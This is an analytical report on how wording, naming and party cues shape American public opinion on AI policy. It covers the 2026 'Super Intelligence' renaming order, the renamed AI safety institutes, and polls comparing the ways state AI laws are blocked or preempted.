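In many American states, citizens can vote directly on a proposed law, and a ballot title describes it. Sponsors often have less control over this title than legislators have over a bill's. In California and Idaho, for example, the attorney general writes it. Sponsors can still choose an attractive name for their campaign, but voters may see different words on the ballot.

A legal dispute over an abortion initiative in Idaho was partly about the term "fetus viability", which appeared in the official titles. The sponsors had called their proposal the Reproductive Freedom and Privacy Act. Shulman (2025), in *Declaration Dr Hillary C Shulman*, gave expert evidence for one side about this uncommon term and about the statement of the initiative's costs. She objected that the statement cited two sections of Idaho law that voters would not know and could not look up. Her report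 did not concern AI, but an AI initiative could easily raise the same problem, since "frontier model" and "preemption" are also unfamiliar to most voters.

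## Names for the technology and for the agencies that oversee it

Most voters have never heard of a "frontier model", but nearly everyone has some picture of "artificial intelligence", which may come from a film, a chatbot or the software that rejected their loan application. Someone who pictures a robot may want the law to require an off switch, while someone who thinks of loan software may want a right to appeal its decisions. A bill that refers to "algorithms" or "automated systems" could make people think of different machines and therefore want different rules, even if its legal definition covered exactly the same products.

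The effect of a name is hard to interpret. If support rises when "AI" replaces "algorithms", people may find "AI" more alarming, or they may believe that the law now covers different things.

### Experiments on terms

The 2019 GovAI survey by Zhang and Dafoe, which tested messages about an arms race with China, also included two experiments on terminology. In one, 2,000 Americans marked which of ten applications they thought used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", with the term chosen at random for each person.

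The term clearly affected the answers for nine of the ten applications, including Google Search, driverless cars and drones. Only social robots got similar answers under all four terms. On average, people who saw "automation" marked about one more application than those who saw "AI", and people who saw "robotics" marked about half an application fewer. Most people in the "AI" group thought virtual assistants and driverless cars used AI, but most did not think Google Search or Google Translate did, though both do. A voter could therefore support an "AI law" without realizing it covered a translation service.

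The other experiment came closer to measuring opinion on regulation. Respondents rated how much they agreed that a technology, described as "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", needs careful management. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.49 for "AI", 1.46 for "AI and robots" and 1.40 for "robots". Chance could easily explain these differences.

The choice of term could still matter. About 82% of respondents agreed with the statement, which left little room for any term to raise support. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. The margin of error on the gap between "AI" and "robots" was about 0.1 points, or 2.5% of the scale, and even whole news articles about AI's risks have raised support for regulation by only about 3%.

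Langer and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*. They described automated decision-making systems with different terms, including the three in the title. The term affected people's perceptions of the systems, such as how complex they seemed, and their evaluations, including how much they trusted the systems. Trust could plausibly affect which rules people want, but the studies did not ask about laws. The results are still a reason to be careful when comparing a poll about "algorithms" with one about "AI".

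### The "Super Intelligence" order

The largest attempt to change the name of the technology is recent. President Trump called for dropping the word "artificial" in July 2025 because, according to Firstpost's *'It's pure genius': Trump wants to rename 'artificial intelligence' because* (2025), he didn't like anything artificial and considered the technology "pure genius". In September 2026 he told the United Nations that the word made intelligence sound fake, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*

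Trump also asked his followers on social media to choose a replacement. He changed one poll after the option "supreme" angered some of his religious supporters, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026). In a vote between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, notes that the order cites no other consultation. The vote is weak evidence of what the public wanted, because the voters were people who follow Trump and they had to pick one of two replacements, with no option to keep the existing name.

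On September 29, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). The official reasons for replacing the name "artificial intelligence" were that the technology now far exceeds what people imagined when the name came into use, and that "artificial" implies it merely imitates human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy had used the name in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.

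The order changed the government's vocabulary and almost nothing else:

- Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that they have no deadline for switching, so a page that still says "AI" does not break the order.
- Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and agencies don't have to alter documents they have already issued.
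- "Super Intelligence" has the same legal definition that federal law already gives to artificial intelligence.
- The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until November 28 to propose a new definition for Congress, which could eventually change the law.

In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes the result as a terminology problem for the people who manage AI rules in organizations, since the legal definitions stay the same for now.

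This is close to a perfect equivalence frame by definition, because the two names are defined identically, but most listeners don't take them to mean the same thing. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026) pointed out a week before the order that "superintelligence" already meant a hypothetical machine that surpasses humans across a broad range of tasks. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" could include a spam filter, which nobody would have called superintelligent before.

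### Who uses the new name

Adoption has been uneven. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) summarizes the magazine's findings from early November:

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities |
| National Institutes of Health | Put up website banners warning visitors that they may see both terms |
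| Pentagon | Announced a project using the old term the day after the order |
| Federal Trade Commission | Wrote "superintelligence" as one word in a press release |
| Health and Human Services | Showed no sign of the new term in recent press releases |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk | Used the new term consistently on company earnings calls |
| Executives at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet | Said "AI" on earnings calls |

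Most government websites had switched by then. But in December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still using "AI".

The public has been slower to adopt the new name. According to EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026), the CNN analyst Harry Enten found that "artificial intelligence" led in Google searches in all 50 states. The linguist Tony Thorne asked whether names for technology should depend on consensus or decree (Thorne's *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, 2026), and so far the decree has not led to consensus. But searches only measure which words people use, and the new name could change how people feel about the technology even if they keep typing "AI".

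Trump has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy". In late October he criticized the Wall Street Journal for not using it and suggested that a further rule was coming. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review is concerned that the term could become a political loyalty test. The administration had already barred the Associated Press from some White House events after the agency did not adopt the name "Gulf of America".

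Whether someone uses the new term is still an unreliable sign of their politics. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview four days after the order, and the conservative outlet Newsmax does not use the new term. But the more closely people associate the term with Trump, the more it will work as a party cue in a poll question or the text of a bill.

### Does the name flatter or alarm?

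The new name could affect public opinion in two opposite ways. "Super" is a word of praise and makes AI sound more capable than "artificial" does, so people may trust the technology more and see less need for rules. Trump's own reasons for the name suggest that he was hoping for something like this. But the name may also alarm people, who may take it literally and want stricter rules for machines that can outthink them. Trump came close to making this argument too in December, when he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

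No published poll or survey experiment appears to have tested the two names against each other since the order. Pollsters have had little reason to switch, because changing the wording would make it harder to compare new results with earlier ones. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026), from November, still used the old name.

Some indirect evidence suggests that calling AI "super" could alarm people. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The AI Policy Institute's statement against building smarter-than-human AI before companies can control it also won wide agreement. These results show that people dislike the idea of machines that surpass them, but not that they would dislike a chatbot more if the government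 called it "super".

The 2019 GovAI survey allows a closer comparison because the same people rated their support for developing AI and for developing "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey described as machines that beat the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks. Average support for AI was slightly above neutral on a five-point scale. Support for high-level machine intelligence was 0.24 points lower, with a margin of error of 0.04, which made it almost exactly neutral. The gap is a rough guide to how much opinion might change if people took the new name literally, but it is not a framing effect, because the questions described different technologies.

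There is less evidence for the flattery prediction. In the May 2024 experiment with mock news articles, only the article on AI's risks detectably changed support for regulation. So if the name makes AI seem both more impressive and more dangerous, the impression of danger is more likely to affect what people want from the law. The effect would probably be small, since one adjective conveys much less than a whole article. It may also fade as people get used to seeing "SI" on government forms, just as the "super" in "supermarket" no longer sounds grand.

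Confusion about what "super intelligence" means could matter more than whether the term sounds flattering or alarming. Suppose a pollster asks whether Congress should ban the development of super intelligence. A respondent who takes the term in its older sense, machines that surpass humanity, may say yes in order to stop such machines. Someone who follows the government's usage, which covers all AI, may say no because a ban would include the software that reads medical scans. Advocates of rules for superintelligence in the older sense also now have to explain that they don't mean all AI.

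An experiment on the name would also have to account for its association with Trump. If Democrats became less favorable to a bill on "Super Intelligence", they might be reacting to the term or to the president who chose it. Researchers could show all respondents the new name and tell only some of them that Trump introduced it, but this would only partly separate the two effects, because many of the others would already know.

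### The renamed institutes

Governments have also renamed the bodies that test AI. In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. But Fortune (2025) reported that the government also said the institute would no longer focus on bias or on disinformation spread with AI.

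The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the removal of bias from the agency's remit. Other critics saw the new name as a gesture towards the Trump administration. The timing is only circumstantial evidence of that motive. The announcement came days after a Paris summit where Vice President JD Vance called for less regulation and neither Britain nor the United States signed the declaration on responsible AI.

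The institute continued much of its technical work, including testing models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Many researchers would call that work AI safety. Under the name "security", the institute stopped working on some of the social harms that "safety" can include and expanded its work on loss of control.

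In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had been used as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and promised that the center would support American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. Critics took the new name as a sign that safety had become less important to the government. But Fortune noted that at his confirmation hearing a few months earlier, Lutnick had praised the AI work of the agency that housed the institute.

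Here too, some of the work survived. The center still tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it has also evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. Other priorities had changed before the name did in June 2025. In March, Wired reported that new instructions to the institute's research partners had dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

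Nobody seems to have tested whether either new name made the public more willing to support the institute. The closest evidence is the seven-country experiment, in which Americans preferred AI rules for safety to rules for innovation. This suggests that the American institute dropped the more popular word from its name. But the preference may not extend from rules to agencies, and most voters have probably never heard of these institutes. The new names were more likely meant for technology companies and other governments, which pay closer attention.

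## Rival names for blocking state AI laws

Both sides have offered names in the fight over preemption, which would stop American states from regulating AI. The first proposal became known as a "moratorium", and some conservative opponents called it "AI amnesty". Supporters said they wanted to replace a "patchwork" of state laws with "one rulebook" or a "national standard". Between 16% and 76% of voters chose the option closest to preemption, depending on the poll.

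### From the tax bill to the FRONTIER Act

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a provision that would have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years. A later version would have let states regulate AI if they gave up some federal money for broadband and AI projects. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026) calls that July 1 vote a clear rejection.

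In November, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes Trump's demand that month for "one Federal Standard" instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The attempt to use the defense bill also failed. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to fight state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with AI laws considered "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money.

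On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Republican representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic representative Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with other members in July, would stop states from putting new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and protect minors.

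Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that none of this had become law by the end of November. On November 19, Trahan called for a version of the FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws in place. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026).

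States have meanwhile kept passing AI laws, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) describes. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its main AI law in May 2026 with one that requires notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

### The polls side by side

The main polls from supporters of preemption are the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) and the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), both from TechNet, a trade association of technology companies. The polling firm Morning Consult ran one four weeks before the Senate vote and the other during the fight over the defense bill.

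Most of the other polls came from opponents. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, published its survey results in *National AI Toplines* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that has publicly warned against preemption, published two YouGov polls, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* and *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*. Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a larger survey by the same group. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*. The AI Policy Institute also asked about state laws in its June 2026 survey.

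Quotation marks in the table show the pollster's exact words. The other entries follow the sponsor's description of the question.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | Wording | National policy only, or no state laws | States may regulate | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, June 2025 | 2,065 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71%, then 76% after arguments | 29%, then 24% | Not offered |
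| TechNet, November 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | The same | 71%, then 75% after arguments | 29%, then 25% | Not offered |
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | Support or oppose the AI moratorium | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | 1,022 voters | Congress should not prohibit state rules "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens" | – | 70% | – |
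| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | 1,000 people | Blocking states from regulating AI through the defense bill | 19% | 57% | – |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 2,257 likely voters | States "should not be allowed to make their own laws regulating artificial intelligence", or should be | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Demand Progress, later in the same survey | 1,529 of them | "A single national standard" that states can't add to, or "a minimum federal standard" that they can | 34% | 53% | 13% |
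| Toscano and Stone, January 2026 | Almost 6,200 people, nationally and in six states | States should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home | – | 62% nationally | – |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "States should not be allowed to regulate AI", or should be, or should be "until Congress passes federal legislation" | 16% | 20%, plus 50% until Congress acts | 14% |

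### The answers on offer

In separate surveys, Demand Progress and the AI Policy Institute described a ban on state AI regulation in nearly the same words. Demand Progress offered one alternative, letting states make their own laws, and 35% of voters chose the ban. The AI Policy Institute added a compromise, letting states regulate until Congress acts, which half of voters chose, while only 16% chose the ban. The compromise is probably the main reason fewer voters chose the ban, although the surveys were also seven months apart.

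The AI Policy Institute described preemption as the weakest proposal it tested and reported that 70% of voters want states to keep some authority. That 70% includes the half of voters who want states to regulate until Congress acts, and they may be content for a federal law to take over afterwards. If they all are, 66% of voters would accept federal law replacing state law and 20% would not. Among voters with an opinion, that is 77% to 23%, almost the same as TechNet's result after it presented its arguments. The institute's result is good evidence that voters oppose a moratorium with no federal law behind it, but much weaker evidence that they oppose preemption in general.

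Many of those voters might still want states to be able to go further than Congress. TechNet and Demand Progress both asked about a single national approach in the same week of November 2025. It won 71% in TechNet's poll, where the alternative was 50 separate state policies, but 34% in Demand Progress's, where the alternative was a federal minimum that states could add to. TechNet's respondents couldn't choose a federal minimum or say they were unsure. The polls used different samples, but that is unlikely to explain a 37-point gap.

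People also choose the federal government more often when asked only who should lead. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 52% of Americans wanted the federal government rather than the states to lead on regulating AI. In a Fox News poll that let voters assign responsibility to more than one institution, 51% gave a great deal of it to the federal government and 39% to state governments (Balara, 2026). Neither question was about whether Congress should block state laws.

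### Different policies under one name

The ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says this confused much of the debate, because preemption usually means that federal rules replace state ones. A voter could oppose the moratorium in one poll and prefer a national policy in another without contradicting themselves.

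Federal rules can be a floor, which lets states be stricter but not more lenient, or a ceiling, which stops states from being stricter. "National standard" could describe either, and TechNet did not specify which in its question. Demand Progress did, and more voters wanted a floor than a ceiling.

The polls also covered different activities. TechNet asked about policy on developing AI, while Toscano and Stone asked about its use in businesses and homes. The FRONTIER Act makes roughly the same distinction, limiting state rules for developers but not for users. Someone who gave the majority answer in both polls could be happy with that bill.

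In the Demand Progress survey, blocking state laws was no more popular when the question included a promise of federal rules. The ban drew 35% when the question mentioned no federal rules, and the single national standard drew 34%. In the last question, 31% said it would make sense to block state laws if there were a federal standard that included transparency requirements for major AI companies. The alternatives also changed between questions, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the promise.

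### How much the names themselves matter

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see different names for the same bill. The nearest comparison for "moratorium" is between the two YouGov polls for the Institute for Family Studies. Support was 18% when people were asked about the moratorium and 19% when they were asked about blocking states through the defense bill. Opposition hardly changed either. This suggests that a majority would oppose the policy even without the word "moratorium", though people had another reason to object in the second poll, since they might not want AI policy in a military bill.

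TechNet's surveys offer a rough test of the arguments behind "patchwork". Each survey asked the main question twice, with nine other questions in between in June and twelve in November. Most of these included arguments for national rules, such as the claim that 50 changing sets of laws would burden small companies. Only one included an argument for state laws. Support for a national policy rose by about 4 points in each survey. There was no control group, and some of the rise may have come from respondents guessing what the pollster wanted, so the arguments seem to have had little effect on people who had already answered once.

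The word "patchwork" appeared in TechNet's summary of the results but not in the questions, which referred to a "fragmented system" or "50 different, changing sets of state laws". Those phrases carry much the same criticism.

The November survey included a small wording test. About half the respondents read that "individual states" should not control AI development for the rest of the country. The others read the same statement about "large states like California or Texas". The two groups add up to the full sample, so Morning Consult evidently split it, presumably at random. Disagreement was 17% in the first group and 23% in the second, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. Agreement was 64% and 60%, a difference that chance could explain. Supporters of preemption often point to California, but naming it alongside Texas seems to have made this argument slightly less persuasive.

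In the Demand Progress poll, Republicans opposed banning state laws by 47% to 41%, then preferred a single national standard to a federal minimum by 46% to 38%. The phrase "national standard" may not explain the shift, because between the two questions respondents read several times that Republicans wanted to block state laws and Democrats didn't. Democrats moved in the opposite direction, from 30% for the ban to 24% for the single standard, as one would expect if people were following their parties. About a third of respondents also seem to have left the survey before the second question, which could have changed the mix of people answering.

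### How each side defends its terms

Opponents can defend "moratorium" as a plain description of the 2025 provision, which would have halted state regulation for a fixed period. They can defend "AI amnesty" on the grounds that companies would have escaped state rules while no federal ones existed, but that term is less accurate because an amnesty normally forgives past offenses. Neither term fits the FRONTIER Act well. It would put new federal duties on developers, and a company that defied an order restricting a dangerous model could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

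Supporters of preemption defend the word "patchwork" by pointing to the number of state proposals. TechNet told respondents that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and argued that startups would struggle to comply with conflicting laws. Many of those bills never become law, and states can copy each other's rules, but a company operating nationally still has to check the law in every state. The word has also spread beyond supporters of preemption. Smith and her co-authors use it in their Lawfare article, and it appeared in the title of a conference panel that included Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who opposes the administration's attempts at preemption.

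The term "national standard" has drawn the most serious dispute over substance. When the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" one, EPIC replied that the framework offered little protection. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) argued that her June draft would raise standards by applying the leading states' rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers nationwide. Both claims could be right, because they concern different proposals. But DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. If it did, federal rules would replace those states' own, and their legislatures might not be able to strengthen them.

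In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal law. This is nearly the opposite of what Trump asked for a year earlier, but the term "national standard" would describe both.

### Did the names affect the votes?

The choice of words for the moratorium is unlikely to have produced the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025. Senators could have cited a poll for either side, and according to the Institute for Family Studies, Americans didn't know about the moratorium when the House passed it.

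Opposition from state officials is a better explanation. Eichen and colleagues report that state attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the moratorium. It would have taken power away from them whatever its name. They also had leverage, because Republican leaders were struggling to win over wavering senators for the tax bill and could not risk losing votes over one provision. Because of that pressure, the 99 votes probably exaggerate how many senators opposed preemption in principle. Once the provision was certain to fail, its remaining supporters had little to gain by voting for it.

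Child-safety groups gave senators another reason to oppose the moratorium. Common Sense Media led 77 organizations in asking congressional leaders to reject it. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn led the fight in the Senate, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). Framing and organized pressure are hard to separate in this case, since the groups applied pressure by describing the moratorium as a threat to children. But their argument was about what would happen to state protections, and it would have worked just as well against a "national standard" with no protections of its own.

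Republicans were also divided. Vice President JD Vance argued for preemption to keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, but Republican-led states had AI laws to protect too. Toscano and Stone tested the electoral risk in an experiment that randomly assigned respondents a Democratic or Republican candidate and one position on AI. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-leaning voters said they would be less likely to support a Republican who backed limits on state AI laws, while those in the states where he did worst favored such a candidate. The researchers caution against taking people's predictions of their own votes literally, but the pattern would give Republicans from safe states a reason to break with the White House.

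Supporters of preemption changed their wording before their prospects improved. By November 2025, the White House was asking for "one Federal Standard", but preemption still failed. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill before he persuaded Trahan. The Institute for Law & AI reports that she was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, the Anthropic model whose release the company restricted because of its hacking abilities. The bill she joined also included safety requirements that the moratorium had lacked.

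Supporters of the FRONTIER Act were still using the word "patchwork". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, just as Trump had described his standard eight months earlier. But the policy had changed from a ten-year halt on most state AI laws to limits on developer rules in three areas. After the midterm elections, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand even in those areas. If Congress agrees, someone will have to decide which state laws count as "more protective", and that decision will affect companies and states far more than the bill's name.

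## How party cues change support for AI policy

In November 2025, President Trump publicly demanded a single federal standard for AI. That month, the Institute for Family Studies found that 25% of Trump's voters supported using the defense bill to block state AI laws, while 43% opposed it and 32% were unsure. Some of these voters may not have known Trump's position. Telling them would have given them a party cue, which might have changed the result.

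### Shortcut or loyalty

Party cues have two main explanations. The first is that voters use them as a shortcut. Few voters will read a 291-page AI bill, so a conservative who learns that trusted Republicans support it can reasonably guess that its contents are acceptable. The second is that people follow their party out of loyalty, and would still support the bill after learning that it contained rules they normally dislike.

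If people follow a party cue only because they lack facts about a bill, telling them what the bill does should weaken the cue's effect. The effect should persist among people who follow the cue out of loyalty, which may also change how they interpret the facts. These two reasons are hard to separate in practice, because someone who has read a summary of a bill can still suspect that party leaders know something the summary left out.

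The best-known evidence that people follow party cues out of loyalty is *Party Over Policy* (2003), four studies by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen. In the first three, people judged a generous or a strict welfare policy, and some were told which party supported it. The attitudes of those who were told depended almost entirely on their party's position, even when the policy clashed with their own ideology. They denied that the party had influenced them, though they expected it to influence other people. The fourth study found that the cue worked by changing what people assumed about the policy's facts and moral meaning, so they probably did not knowingly put party before policy.

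### From invented laws to real news

Party cues can also outweigh money, at least in hypothetical choices. In October 2025, the news organization POLITICO and the polling firm Public First asked 2,051 American adults about two invented laws, changing only who endorsed them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025). Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* calls the experiment randomized and reports that the median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed.

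The radio station WJBC reports that Republican voters would pay only $27 a month for a bill endorsed by Republican lawmakers but not Trump. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 would pay $61 a month for a bill backed by Democrats, but would support one backed by Trump only if it cut their taxes by at least $33 a month. The difference between the two endorsements was therefore worth $94 a month to them, or more than $1,100 a year.

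The shortcut account, rather than loyalty, could explain some of these amounts. A Trump supporter might assume that a bill Trump endorsed would bring benefits worth more than $65 a month. The respondents also had little else to judge the laws by, and none of them had to pay.

Cues seem much weaker in ordinary news coverage. Rasmus Skytte took 70 real news articles about political proposals and made a copy of each without the party cues. In survey experiments with 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinions of the policies, according to a summary titled *Real News, Weak Party Cues* (2025). Real articles describe the policy in more detail, and their cues are often subtle or ambiguous. The result fits the shortcut account, since people with more information should depend less on the cue.

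It is also a better guide than the tax experiment to how one news story might affect support for an AI bill. But a political campaign repeats its cues for months, and readers may already know a party's position even when an article doesn't name the party.

### Hearing the arguments before the cue

Kashner and Stalinski (2024), in *Preempting polarization*, tested whether people resist a party cue better if they have already formed an opinion. They chose net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, because most Americans had not yet taken a side on it. All 851 Republicans in the experiment watched videos of the arguments for and against it, wrote at least 20 words about which argument convinced them, and read that Republicans opposed net neutrality and Democrats supported it. The experiment varied only whether they read the parties' positions before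 or after watching the videos and writing their responses.

Participants then divided a 50-cent bonus between themselves and a charity that campaigns for net neutrality. Those who had heard the arguments first gave 21.6% of it (about 11 cents), compared with 14.7% (about 7 cents) among those who had learned the party positions first. The difference was statistically significant. The groups still differed in their support for net neutrality in a follow-up survey, which the median participant took 30 days later. Participants were not told the purpose of the follow-up.

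Republicans who learned the party positions first were also 16 percentage points less likely to choose an argument in favor of net neutrality. They had watched the same videos as everyone else, so the cue seems to have influenced which arguments they found convincing. This fits the loyalty account better than the shortcut account, although people could reasonably give more weight to an argument that politicians they trust accept.

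When Kashner and Stalinski repeated the experiment with 841 Democrats, the order made no detectable difference to donations. Democrats already tended to support net neutrality, so there may have been less room for an effect, and some may have thought their party would handle the issue without their money. Giving people the arguments early can protect an opinion from a later cue, but the evidence comes from one party and one issue.

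### How far apart the parties are on AI

In April 2025, Eichen and colleagues found that 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. They had expected a partisan divide, but described Democrats and Republicans as "of one mind". Polls since then have found gaps of very different sizes:

| Question | Date (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | June | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
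| Opposes new data centers nearby | February–March | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| Opposes new data centers nearby | June–July | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | February–March | 73% | 8% | 65 points |

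The first row comes from the AI Policy Institute and the rest from two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, the first of which polled 1,330 adults. In the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the political scientist Matt Levendusky called the lack of polarization on AI "particularly striking". Majorities of both parties said the government had done too little, but the 24-point gap between them is sizable.

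Part of that gap may come from the question's wording. Donald Trump, a Republican, was president in 2026, so saying that "the government" had done too little meant criticizing his administration. Among Republicans, 39% said the government had done about the right amount, compared with 14% of Democrats. The gap was much smaller on the off-switch question, which did not involve judging the government.

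Naming Harris and Trump produced by far the largest partisan gap, at 65 points. The Annenberg center noted that this was the smallest gap among the eight issues on which it compared the two politicians. The gap was 66 points on prescription drug prices and 74 to 79 points on the other six issues. The result shows that people can readily divide by party on AI when a question names politicians. It doesn't show that the parties want different AI laws, because the question measures opinions of Harris and Trump.

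The gap on regulation did not widen between the two surveys. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, and the share of Republicans who opposed a local data center rose by 15 points in four months, which is too much to be due to chance. The rise happened under a president who has embraced AI.

#### Signs of a wider divide

Opinions of AI companies have become more partisan. In 2024, Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation 1 point higher than Democrats did. By May 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to an annual poll by Axios and the Harris Poll (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Over the previous year, 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI, compared with 35% of Democrats.

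Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point. It had clashed with the Trump administration earlier in the year over safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. People may therefore be responding to each company's relationship with Trump as well as to AI. A company's reputation is also a poor measure of which laws people want, since someone can admire OpenAI and still want the government to test its models.

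Beliefs about AI's economic effects may also divide the public. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by how they expected AI to affect jobs, prices and product quality. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred education and retraining. These beliefs tended to match people's existing politics. The researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the divisions, but they did not test whether a politician's message would widen them.

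The parties already differ on foreign policy. In May 2026, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently (Balara). In a September POLITICO poll, Trump voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of China and other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

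Voters do not yet consistently favor either party on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead on the issue in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant lead for Democrats. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage, although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

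### Attaching politicians to AI policies

The largest party differences on specific AI policies come from a poll that labelled each proposal with a party. *CAP Utilites and Data Centers Polling* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives the results for four proposals on data centers, one of which was the think tank's own.

| Proposal | Label | Harris voters in favor | Trump voters in favor |
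|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies must pay the full cost of their power | "Some Democrats" | 97% | 42% |
| They must also use clean energy | "Some Democrats" | 94% | 24% |
| No new AI data centers until their effects can be addressed | "Some Democrats" | 95% | 22% |
| AI companies voluntarily build their own power stations | "Some Republicans" | 17% | 93% |

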